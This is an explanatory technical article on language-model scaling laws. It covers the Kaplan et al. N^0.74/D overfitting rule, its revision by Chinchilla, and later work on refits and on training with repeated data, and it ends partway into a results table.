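# The N^0.74/D overfitting law of Kaplan et al. (2020) and its revision by Chinchilla

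## The 2020 experiment and where N^0.74/D comes from

The N^0.74/D overfitting law is an empirical rule for how much text a language model needs as it gets larger. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) derived it from training experiments at OpenAI. N is the size of the model and D is the size of the dataset. Under this rule, the harm from having too little data depends only on the ratio N^0.74/D. Because the exponent is below one, data can grow more slowly than the model. A model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much text. The same paper contains a separate rule, with confusingly similar exponents, for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study revised the budget rule.

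A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" may be split into "un", "believe" and "able" (USCC, *AI Technology Stack Glossary*, 2026). The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is the number of parameters. An epoch is one full pass over the training dataset.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens and expressed in nats. A loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in ten.

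The loss that matters is on test text, which the model never sees in training. A large model that trains on a small dataset many times starts to memorize chance details of that dataset. Its loss on the training text keeps falling, while its loss on the test text levels off and then rises. This is overfitting, and the simplest defence is early stopping, ending the run when the test loss stops improving.

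### The experiment

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web documents, totaling 22.9 billion tokens, that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They set aside 0.66 billion tokens for testing, which left about 22 billion for training. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets ranged from the full 22 billion tokens down to a subset 1,024 times smaller, with about 22 million.

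N excludes the embedding parameters, which turn each vocabulary item into a list of numbers. A small model with two layers of width 128 has about 390,000 parameters by this count, while its embedding table holds another 6.4 million. The team excluded embeddings because the loss then followed a much cleaner trend across models of different depths.

By default, a run lasted 250,000 updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is 131 billion tokens, or about six passes over the full training set, so even the runs used to represent unlimited data repeated text. The team justified using them this way by observing that all but the largest models showed no sign of overfitting on the full set.

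Every model trained on the subsets used 10% dropout, a standard guard against overfitting that randomly switches off a tenth of a network's internal signals at each step. Each run ended when the test loss stopped falling. The smallest subset supplied only 40 updates per epoch, so a run of default length would have passed over it about 6,000 times, but early stopping ended such runs long before that. The law therefore doesn't include the number of epochs as a variable. It describes the loss at the point where further passes stopped helping.

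### One formula for model size and data

The law builds on two simpler measurements. With ample data, the loss fell as a power of model size, (Nc/N)^0.076, so each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. To measure the effect of data, Kaplan et al. trained one model of roughly 700 million parameters on subsets of the data of different sizes and found that the loss fell as (Dc/D)^0.095. Nc and Dc are scale constants that change with the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning.

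To cover both variables at once, Kaplan and colleagues proposed

L(N,D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

where L is the early-stopped test loss, D counts unique tokens, and αN and αD are the exponents for model size and data. Three principles led them to this shape:

- A new vocabulary or tokenizer should rescale the whole loss by some factor, and the formula has to accommodate that. It can, through new values of Nc and Dc.
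- With unlimited data the formula must reduce to the law for model size, and with an unlimited model to the law for data. When D goes to infinity the second term vanishes, the two αD's cancel, and (Nc/N)^αN remains. When N goes to infinity, (Dc/D)^αD remains.
- At very large D, the loss should have a series expansion in whole powers of 1/D. The argument is that overfitting reflects the statistical noise of a finite dataset, whose variance shrinks as 1/D.

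Kaplan et al. call the 1/D principle speculative and say they would not have trusted it much without supporting data. The principle explains why the formula is asymmetric, with no separate exponent on Dc/D and a compensating exponent of αN/αD on the model-size term.

The exponent on N does not depend on that principle, however. Kaplan and colleagues mention a symmetric alternative, [(Nc/N)^αN + (Dc/D)^αD]^β, which has no expansion in whole powers of 1/D. Dividing it by its value at unlimited data still gives a function of N^(αN/αD)/D alone. The 1/D assumption determines how quickly overfitting fades as data grows, whereas the exponent on N comes from comparing how quickly the loss falls with model size and with data. Suppose data grows as N^p. The loss when only data is limited then falls as N^(−p·αD), and the loss when only model size is limited falls as N^(−αN). The two fall at the same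 rate when p = αN/αD. In these experiments, doubling the data lowered the loss a little more than doubling the parameters did, so p is below one.

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, had already fitted a joint formula to image classifiers and language models, which Kaplan and colleagues describe as similar to theirs. The core of the earlier formula is the sum of a data term, a model-size term, and a constant for irreducible error. In such a sum, cutting the dataset adds the same amount of loss to a small model as to a large one. In the 2020 formula, the data and model-size terms sit inside one bracket, and the same cut raises the large model's loss more. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also found this pattern in models trained on repeated data.

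The 2020 formula also lacks the constant, so its predicted loss falls to zero with unlimited parameters and data. Real text can't reach zero loss because nobody can fully predict the next word. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledges that the curves must eventually flatten, but found no sign of this in the range it tested.

### The overfitting penalty

The overfitting penalty is the fraction by which the loss on a finite dataset exceeds the loss of the same model with unlimited data:

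δL = L(N,D)/L(N,∞) − 1

It differs from the gap between test loss and training loss, which many people use as a gauge of overfitting and which, Kaplan and colleagues note, greatly overstates the damage. Since L(N,∞) is [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD)]^αD, dividing it into the full formula gives

δL = [1 + (N/Nc)^(αN/αD) · Dc/D]^αD − 1

N and D now appear only in the ratio N^(αN/αD)/D, and everything else is constant. Two runs with the same ratio have the same percentage penalty, whatever their sizes. While the term after the 1 is small, the penalty is close to αD times that term, so halving the data roughly doubles the penalty. Once the term is large, the outer exponent of about 0.1 makes the penalty grow slowly.

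When the team plotted measured penalties against the ratio, the results for different models and subsets fell close to the predicted curve. The check is weakest for the largest models because their baseline was the full 22 billion tokens, where the formula already predicts a penalty of nearly 3% for a model of 1.5 billion parameters.

The number 0.74 comes from fitting the formula to all the runs together. This joint fit gave αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10^13 and Dc = 1.8 × 10^13, and 0.076/0.103 is 0.74. The separate fits for size and data give 0.076/0.095, which is 0.80. The paper's introduction prints 0.74 beside the exponents from the separate fits, so dividing those exponents does not give the printed number. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" describes the two sets of values as very slightly different. They may differ because the data-only curve came from a single finite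 model, whose loss flattens a little on the larger subsets.

The choice of exponent hardly matters within the measured range, but over a thousandfold increase in model size, the data must grow about 160 times with an exponent of 0.74 and about 250 times with an exponent of 0.80.

With the joint-fit constants, the "8x, roughly 5x" example works out as follows.

| Parameters (N) | Unique tokens (D) | (N/Nc)^(αN/αD) · Dc/D | Penalty |
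|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 0.23 | 2.2% |
| 8 billion | 22 billion | 1.08 | 7.8% |
| 8 billion | 102 billion | 0.23 | 2.2% |

Increasing the parameters eightfold multiplies N^0.74/D by 8^0.74, or about 4.6. On the original dataset, the overfitting penalty rises from roughly 2% to roughly 8%, and 4.6 times as much data brings it back to roughly 2%. Rounding 4.6 to five is harmless, particularly since an exponent of 0.80 would give 5.3. However, eight billion parameters is already more than five times the size of the largest model in the experiment.

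Kaplan and colleagues condensed this into a rule of thumb for avoiding overfitting:

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

For a billion parameters this comes to 23 billion tokens, about the size of WebText2. The factor of 5,000 depends on how much overfitting one tolerates. Kaplan et al. set the limit at 0.02, their estimate of how much the loss varies between runs that differ only in their random seed. They evidently treated 0.02 as a fraction of the loss, because putting that penalty into the formula and solving for D at a billion parameters gives about 5,300 × N^0.74. Variation in the loss would more naturally be measured in nats. The fitted loss at a billion parameters is about 2.3 nats, so a limit of 0.02 nats would be less than 1% of the loss and would raise the factor to about 13,000. An appendix to the paper also puts run-to-run variation at 0.05 for a model of 3 million parameters. The factor of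 5,000 is therefore approximate, though the exponent does not depend on the tolerance chosen.

Earlier work had found that data should grow faster than model size, not slower. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, on increasingly large portions of a billion-word corpus and looked for the best model size for each. That size grew as the 0.69 to 0.78 power of the data for word prediction and as the 0.78 to 0.92 power for character prediction. At an exponent of 0.69, a model eight times larger goes with about 20 times the data.

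The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hestness and colleagues looked for the best model for a given dataset, and they trained their word models without dropout. Under the 2020 formula, no model is best for a given dataset, because with early stopping a larger model always does at least slightly better. The 2020 rule instead gives the amount of data a model needs before more data would barely help. The networks also differed, and neither paper isolates how much each difference contributes.

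### The compute-optimal rule

The paper's second claim is about compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Training on one token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the parameter adjustments, so C is roughly 6 × N × tokens processed. For a fixed C, a larger model can be trained on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split between model size and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss.

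To find the best use of a compute budget C, Kaplan and colleagues used learning curves, which track the loss during training, and ignored overfitting by assuming unlimited data. Larger models learned more from each token, so the best strategy was to train a very large model and stop well before convergence, at about 10% above the loss it would have reached. Across budgets, the best model size N grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens processed D as C^0.27. The exponents sum to one because C is proportional to ND. Dividing 0.27 by 0.73 gives D ∝ N^0.37.

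The paper therefore gives two data exponents for two different questions. The overfitting exponent, 0.74, applies when a model can train repeatedly on a fixed set of unique text until more passes stop helping. The compute-optimal exponent, 0.37, applies to a single pass over fresh text, where the number of unique tokens equals the number processed. That run ends early because using the compute on a larger model would lower the loss more. A model eight times larger needs 4.6 times the data under the overfitting rule and 2.2 times under the compute-optimal rule.

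The exponents 0.73 and 0.74 are close by coincidence. The best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, an exponent derived from learning curves. The 0.74 comes from early-stopped runs on subsets of the data, and it is the power of model size at which data must grow to hold overfitting constant. Either exponent could change without the other. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, Chinchilla later replaced the compute-optimal rule with one in which model size and tokens grow at comparable rates. That result doesn't settle whether 0.74 is right for a fixed dataset.

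At the scale of the 2020 experiments, the two rules require similar amounts of text. For a compute budget of one PF-day (8.64 × 10^19 operations), the paper's fits, adjusted for batch size, give an optimum of 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The overfitting rule requires about 28 billion tokens for a model of that size. At 1,000 PF-days, the optimum is about 200 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens, while the overfitting rule requires 1.2 trillion tokens.

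Kaplan and colleagues noticed this divergence. If their trends continued, compute-optimal training would eventually overfit even without repeating a token, so they concluded that the trends must break down at some scale well beyond the models they had trained.

### What the authors left open

The most serious caveat is about regularization, meaning techniques such as dropout that limit overfitting. Every run used 10% dropout. A model with a thousand parameters trained on 22 billion tokens hardly needs dropout, while one with a billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens might need far more than 10%. Kaplan and colleagues say that they did not tune the rate and that better regularization or data augmentation could change their results "quantitatively or qualitatively". If the best rate varies with model size, the measured exponent reflects the choice of 10% as well as the data. *Prescriptive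 Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) later found that strong weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters toward zero, cut the fitted overfitting coefficient by about 70%.

The formula also fitted poorly on the smallest dataset, which had 22 million tokens. Kaplan et al. suggest that a dataset this small may be in a different regime, because overfitting starts very early in training. Without those runs, D spans a little over two orders of magnitude and N about six, so the ratio's dependence on D was tested over a narrower range. The exponent for D is also the one that shifted between fits, from 0.095 to 0.103.

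Kaplan et al. also had no theory that predicts the exponents. Noise in a finite dataset gives a reason to expect a 1/D correction for a model of fixed size. But they called the reason the loss of a very large model should fall roughly as the inverse tenth root of the data "mysterious", and without an explanation they could not say when the fits would hold.

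## Single-pass experiments: Chinchilla and the explanations of the gap

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), from DeepMind, remeasured the compute-optimal rule and found that model size and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, whereas the 2020 rule put most of any extra compute into model size. The team trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Here D counts the tokens processed, nearly all of them unique because the runs made roughly one pass over their text, and N includes the embedding parameters.

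### Three estimates of the best model size

The team estimated how the best model size N grows with compute C in three ways.

- **Training curves.** They trained each model size four times, with run lengths spanning a factor of 16, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave N ∝ C^0.50.
- **Fixed budgets.** They picked nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and spent each one on models of many sizes, with fewer tokens for the larger models. Plotted against model size, the loss formed a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find its lowest point. This gave N ∝ C^0.49.
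- **A formula for the loss.** They fitted one equation to the final losses from both experiments. This gave N ∝ C^0.46.

Kaplan et al. (2020) found that the optimal model size grows with compute raised to the power 0.73. Under this rule, ten times the compute calls for a model over five times as large and a dataset less than twice as large. With an exponent of 0.50, both grow about 3.2 times.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules directly at 10^21 operations. The 2020 rule gave an optimal size of 4.7 billion parameters, while their own training curves gave 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

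The larger test used the compute budget of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The three methods estimated the best model size for that budget at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Extrapolating the 2020 formula to the same budget gives about 800 billion, so Gopher was too small by that formula but too large by the three methods. The team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

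Chinchilla also had a different optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of sources, so the comparison does not isolate model size. Its training was not strictly single-pass either, since the run covered its Wikipedia text 3.4 times and its largest web collection 1.24 times. Still, a model a quarter of Gopher's size outperformed it at the same compute, and the smaller test, which had fewer confounding differences, supported the same conclusion.

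### The additive formula and its data exponent

The formula behind the third estimate is

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the loss added by limited model size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training. Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted a sum with the same basic form in 2019.

The compute-optimal split follows from C ≈ 6ND. At a fixed budget, raising N by 1% means cutting D by about 1%. The first change reduces the model-size shortfall by α% of its value, and the second increases the data shortfall by β% of its value. At the best split these effects cancel:

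α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Solving for D gives D ∝ N^(α/β). Substituting this into C ≈ 6ND gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). With Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded values of α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the data exponent α/β is about 1.19, so data should grow slightly faster than model size.

This 1.19 and the 0.74 of the overfitting law are each the exponent for model size divided by the exponent for data, but the 0.74 describes repeated training on a fixed dataset. The DeepMind runs stopped after about one pass, so B/D^β combines the loss from having too little text with the loss from making too few updates. More passes over the same text could reduce this term. The additive law is therefore not a new measurement of the 2020 penalty.

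The constant E also changes the mathematics. In the additive formula, the fraction by which limited data raises the loss is

δL = (B/D^β) / (E + A/N^α)

As the model grows, the denominator approaches E and the percentage penalty comes to depend on D alone, so no single ratio of N to D determines it. With the corrected constants given below, a trillion-parameter model needs only about 1.6 times as many tokens as a billion-parameter model to have the same percentage penalty, compared with about 160 times as many under N^0.74/D.

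Once E is subtracted from the loss, the penalty again depends on a single ratio, that of the data shortfall to the model-size shortfall. This ratio stays constant when D grows as N^(α/β). In the 2020 formula, which has no E, a single exponent both keeps the two shortfalls in proportion and holds the percentage penalty constant. In the additive formula, growing D as N^(α/β) keeps the shortfalls in proportion but does not hold the penalty at a constant percentage of the full loss.

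### What the replication found wrong

The formula fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter at the scale of Chinchilla, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI investigated the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered 245 runs from the vector graphics of a published figure, excluded five outliers with very few tokens per parameter, and refitted the formula.

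They found two mistakes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More importantly, the original fitting code averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. The resulting numbers were so small that the optimizer stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed. The second mistake also explains why the paper reported an implausibly narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the compute exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

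| Constant | Original fit | Epoch AI refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Data exponent α/β | 1.19 | 0.95 |

For Gopher's budget, the original constants give an optimum of about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. The refit gives about 72 billion and 1.3 trillion, close to Chinchilla. The correction brought the three methods into agreement and strengthened the paper's main conclusion. Besiroglu and colleagues list several studies, some of them Epoch AI's own, that had relied on the faulty constants.

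The value of 0.95 is still uncertain. The refit gives N ∝ C^0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, and a data exponent of 0.74 would require C^0.575, more than three standard errors away. But that standard error assumes a particular choice of runs and fitting method. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all below 10^21 operations, as a software check, and found an α of 0.351 and a β of 0.459, which give a data exponent of 0.77. Fits to the same experiment have given data exponents of 1.19, 0.95 and 0.77, the first of which reflects a known mistake.

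Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found this kind of instability in four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They searched for constants that fit the measurements at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When these alternative fits were extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, their predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arises because the standard procedure often misses the best fit, but in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

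### How much text each rule requires

The table compares the rules at three model sizes.

| Rule | 1 billion parameters | 175 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, compute-optimal (tokens processed once) | 18 billion | 120 billion | 230 billion |
| Kaplan and colleagues, overfitting (unique tokens, reused) | 23 billion | 1.0 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, compute-optimal (tokens processed once) | 20 billion | 3.7 trillion | 21 trillion |

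The Kaplan figures are calculated from the published formulas. The compute-optimal row starts from the Kaplan optimum at one PF-day, 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and scales the tokens as N^0.37. Using the Kaplan compute law with C = 6ND instead gives about half as many tokens at each size, with the same trend. The overfitting row is 5,000 × N^0.74. The Chinchilla row comes from the training-curve method. For 175 billion parameters, the Chinchilla paper gives 4.2 trillion tokens in its text but 3.7 trillion in its table.

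The three rules nearly agree at a billion parameters, where the 2020 experiments had data. At a trillion parameters, Chinchilla's rule requires about 90 times as much text as the 2020 compute-optimal rule and almost six times as much as the overfitting rule.

This removes the conflict that Kaplan and colleagues noticed between their two rules. At 20 tokens per parameter, any model above about 1.7 billion parameters has more text than the 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens needed to limit overfitting. Under Chinchilla's rule, the overfitting law becomes a practical constraint only when developers run short of new text.

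### Why the 2020 compute exponent was higher

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment. Training usually lowers this rate gradually, and a run reaches its best loss when the decline ends when the run does. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of about 130 billion tokens for all models and took the losses of shorter runs from partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were worse than a short run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed to model size. Most of their models had over 500 million parameters, many of the 2020 models had under 100 million, and the best achievable loss does not follow an exact power law between those sizes.

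*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap to parameter counting. Embedding parameters grow in proportion to a network's width, while the rest grow roughly as the cube of the width. Embeddings therefore make up much of a small model and almost none of a large one. Leaving them out, as the 2020 study did, makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to rise faster with compute.

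To test this, they took the additive formula fitted to DeepMind's runs, rewrote it in terms of non-embedding parameters and compute, and simulated training curves for 20 models from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, about the range of the 2020 study. The best model size for a given compute C grew as C^0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and as C^0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. (Both 0.74s are powers of compute, while the one in N^0.74/D is a power of model size.) Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted it would fall.

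In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 setup at a scale closer to the original. They analyzed over 900 runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters, using two web datasets. They started from the 2020 paper's raw exponent of 0.88, then changed the setup one step at a time. The better-known exponent of 0.73 includes a correction for batch size, the number of tokens processed per update.

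| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting last-layer compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer converts the network's internal signals into a score for every item in the vocabulary. Omitting it understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the opening stage of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 paper it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the entire optimal run for many small models. Those models needed extra tokens to get past it, which inflated the optimal token count at small compute budgets and made its growth at larger budgets look slow. The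 final step set the batch size, the learning rate and another optimizer setting separately for each model size.

Matching the learning-rate decay to the run length changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached an exponent of about 0.50 with a constant learning rate. Decay lowered the loss, but the exponent did not depend on it. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown the effect on the loss and assumed that decay would also change the exponent.

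In both replications, learning-rate decay was not the main cause of the gap, and leaving out vocabulary-sized layers was a major cause. They differ on how much that omission explains. Pearce and Song move the exponent from about 0.50 to 0.74 by changing the count alone. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 with their tuned settings by restoring both the 2020 count and the long warmup. The size of each step in their table also depends on the order of the changes. Their evidence on warmup and tuning is stronger because their experiments used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's.

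Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found separate support for the counting explanation by altering the parameter counts in the reconstructed Chinchilla data and refitting the formula. Multiplying every count by the same factor barely changed the exponents. Adding or subtracting a fixed number, which resembles including or omitting embeddings, moved α to values between 0.20 and 0.48 while β stayed about the same. With β near 0.37, subtraction can lower the data exponent from 0.95 to about 0.54, much of the way to the 2020 compute-optimal value of 0.37.

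These explanations all concern the compute exponent, not the 0.74 in N^0.74/D, which was measured separately. Parameter counting could still have affected the 0.74. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in Pearce and Song's analysis, including embeddings raised the loss exponent for model size from 0.135 to 0.366. If the 2020 value of αN had a similar bias, the true αN/αD would be above 0.74. Neither replication reran the subset experiment, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

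### Later estimates and differences between datasets

Most later estimates for text keep the compute exponent near 0.5, but the best number of tokens per parameter varies. Schaeffer and colleagues found that Chinchilla's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter under all three interpretations of the counts. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two web datasets. This ratio showed no clear trend as compute grew and was similar across data selection methods.

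Some of the variation comes from the fixed-budget method. Czech and colleagues showed that the loss curve at a fixed budget is not a true parabola when α and β differ, so the fitted minimum is slightly off the real one. Centering the tests on the wrong model sizes adds to the error. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, the method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the additive formula to the same runs. The estimated waste was only 6.5% of the training compute, because the loss changes little near its minimum.

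The additive formula's assumption that extra data helps every model size equally may be too simple. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, relaxed that assumption by raising the sum of the two shortfalls to a power k:

L(N,D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is Chinchilla's formula. Fits to 404 runs from an earlier project called Farseer and 134 new runs gave k between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. A k below one means that extra data helps large models more, as in the 2020 formula. This interaction therefore appears in ordinary pretraining runs too, not only when data is repeated until the loss stops falling. On the original Chinchilla runs, however, k was much closer to one.

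The best data exponent is still α/β under this formula, because raising the sum to a power does not move its minimum. The exponent is 0.82 on the Farseer runs and 1.16 on the team's own, so the best number of tokens per parameter falls with scale on the Farseer runs and rises on the team's. Videau and colleagues concluded that the direction depends on the data and architecture. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues instead that α and β are both one third, which makes the data exponent exactly one. The best number of tokens per parameter would then stay constant with scale, and datasets would differ only in what that number is. The paper cites the Farseer runs as support, but Videau and colleagues estimated the ratio directly from the slope of the loss on those runs and found that it falls as compute grows.

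Data quality may also matter. Czech and colleagues' compilation of published results lists the compute exponents reported by the Chinese lab DeepSeek as 0.45 and 0.52 for earlier and later versions of its own dataset and 0.58 for OpenWebText2. DeepSeek attributes the differences to better text favoring larger models. But Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on OpenWebText2. They suspect that DeepSeek got a higher figure because it repeated the data, as OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens.

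## Repeated-data experiments and theory: what governs overfitting

Chinchilla's runs used each token only once, so they cannot distinguish the harm of having too little text from the harm of training too briefly. Experiments that reuse a fixed dataset can separate these effects because they vary the number of unique tokens and the number of passes independently. This makes them a more direct test of the 2020 penalty, which also comes from runs that repeated their data.

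### Repeated tokens as discounted data

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, kept the additive Chinchilla formula but replaced the token count with a smaller, effective count. With U for unique tokens and R for the number of epochs after the first, it is

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

The constant R* sets how quickly repeated text loses value. The first repeats count almost as much as fresh text, and later ones add exponentially less. Lovelace and colleagues fitted this formula to their own runs and got an R* of about 7.8. At that value, four epochs are worth about 3.5 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth 7.6, and no number of epochs is worth more than 8.8. Muennighoff and colleagues discounted parameters in the same way once a model exceeded the compute-optimal size for its unique data.

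Under this formula, the loss can level off with more epochs but never rise. In practice it does rise, as Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* with 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues had acknowledged the discrepancy and removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the heavy repetition that the 2020 law covers.

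### A separate penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues added an explicit overfitting term. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. The runs that repeated data used models with 25 million to 500 million parameters and 50 million to 800 million unique tokens.

They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to 60 single-epoch runs. They then used it to predict the loss of 81 multi-epoch runs as if every repeated token had been new. The amount by which the real loss exceeded the prediction is the cost of repetition. It grew with the number of epochs and the model size, and it shrank with more unique data. The simplest formula for it has one fitted constant, P:

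penalty = P × R × (N/U)

A more flexible version has four constants:

penalty = P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

Either version of the penalty is added to the Chinchilla formula, with U × (1 + R) as the token count, and is zero for a single epoch. Repeating tokens therefore reduces the loss from short training but increases overfitting. For a model with about 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the penalty after eight epochs is about 0.135 nats.

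The one-constant version explained 95% of the variance in the multi-epoch losses, the four-constant version 99%, and the effective-token formula 58%. The new versions also did better than the formula on the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, which were not used to design the new versions.

### What the fits imply for the 0.74 exponent

If the number of epochs is fixed, the four-constant penalty stays the same as long as N/U^γ does. To keep the penalty constant, unique data U must therefore grow as N^(1/γ), so 1/γ is the counterpart of Kaplan's 0.74. The table lists the fitted constants, and its last column gives the exponent when the number of epochs can vary, as derived below.

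| Runs | δ | κ | γ | Data exponent, fixed epochs (1/γ) | Data exponent, best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, weight decay 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 0.53 |
| Web text, weight decay 1.0 | 1.57 | 1.37 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Educational web text, weight decay 0.1 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 0.54 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' runs | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 0.55 |

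With an exponent of 1.57, a model eight times larger needs 26 times as much unique text. Under the 2020 law's exponent of 0.74, it needs 4.6 times as much. The two exponents describe different experiments, so they do not contradict each other.

The main difference is that the 2020 runs used early stopping. Lovelace and colleagues ran every model for a set number of epochs and recorded the final loss, even if the loss had been lower earlier. Large models overfit sooner, so a fixed number of epochs hurts them more.

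The fitted law can be used to estimate how much this matters by choosing the best number of epochs for each model. More epochs shrink the Chinchilla data term and enlarge the penalty. When the best number of epochs is large, these effects balance where β times the data term equals δ times the penalty. At this balance, raising N by 1% raises the penalty by κ%. Raising U by 1% lowers the data term by β% and the penalty by γκ%, a combined reduction equal to (δ + γκ)% of the penalty. The excess loss therefore stays constant when U grows as N^(κ/(δ+γκ)), or about N^0.53 for the first row of the table. With the best number of epochs, the exponents for all four rows are below one and nearly agree, although they differ widely at a fixed number of epochs.

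Two smaller differences remain. First, the 2020 penalty is a percentage of the loss, while this one is in nats. Larger models have a lower loss to begin with, so a fixed percentage is a smaller penalty in nats, and staying within it takes more data. For 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, where the law predicts the best run is about eight epochs, the exponent is 0.49 with the penalty in nats and 0.65 with it as a percentage. Second, N here includes the embeddings. The input and output vocabulary layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in the 25-million-parameter model and a sixth in the 500-million one. Leaving them out, as the 2020 study did, would lower these exponents by roughly a quarter.

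These figures are calculated from published constants, and picking the best of several completed runs is not quite the same as stopping one run early. Still, they support the 2020 claim that unique data can grow more slowly than the model, although they do not reproduce the exponent of 0.74.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, followed the 2020 procedure more closely by recording the lowest validation loss in each run. Their overfitting term is N^γ/D^δ, where D counts unique examples and the exponents are separate from those above. For small transformers trained on TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, they found γ = 0.032 and δ = 0.480. Holding that term constant requires data to grow only as N^0.07, so model size hardly matters. Measuring the penalty as a percentage would again give a higher exponent. The typical model had about 3 million parameters and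 2 million unique training tokens, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

### Larger models or more epochs

Lovelace and colleagues tested their law by training models with the size and number of epochs that each formula recommended for the same compute and unique data. The table shows each model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Unique tokens, compute (FLOP) | Chinchilla formula | Effective-token formula | Added-penalty formula |
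|---|---|---|---|
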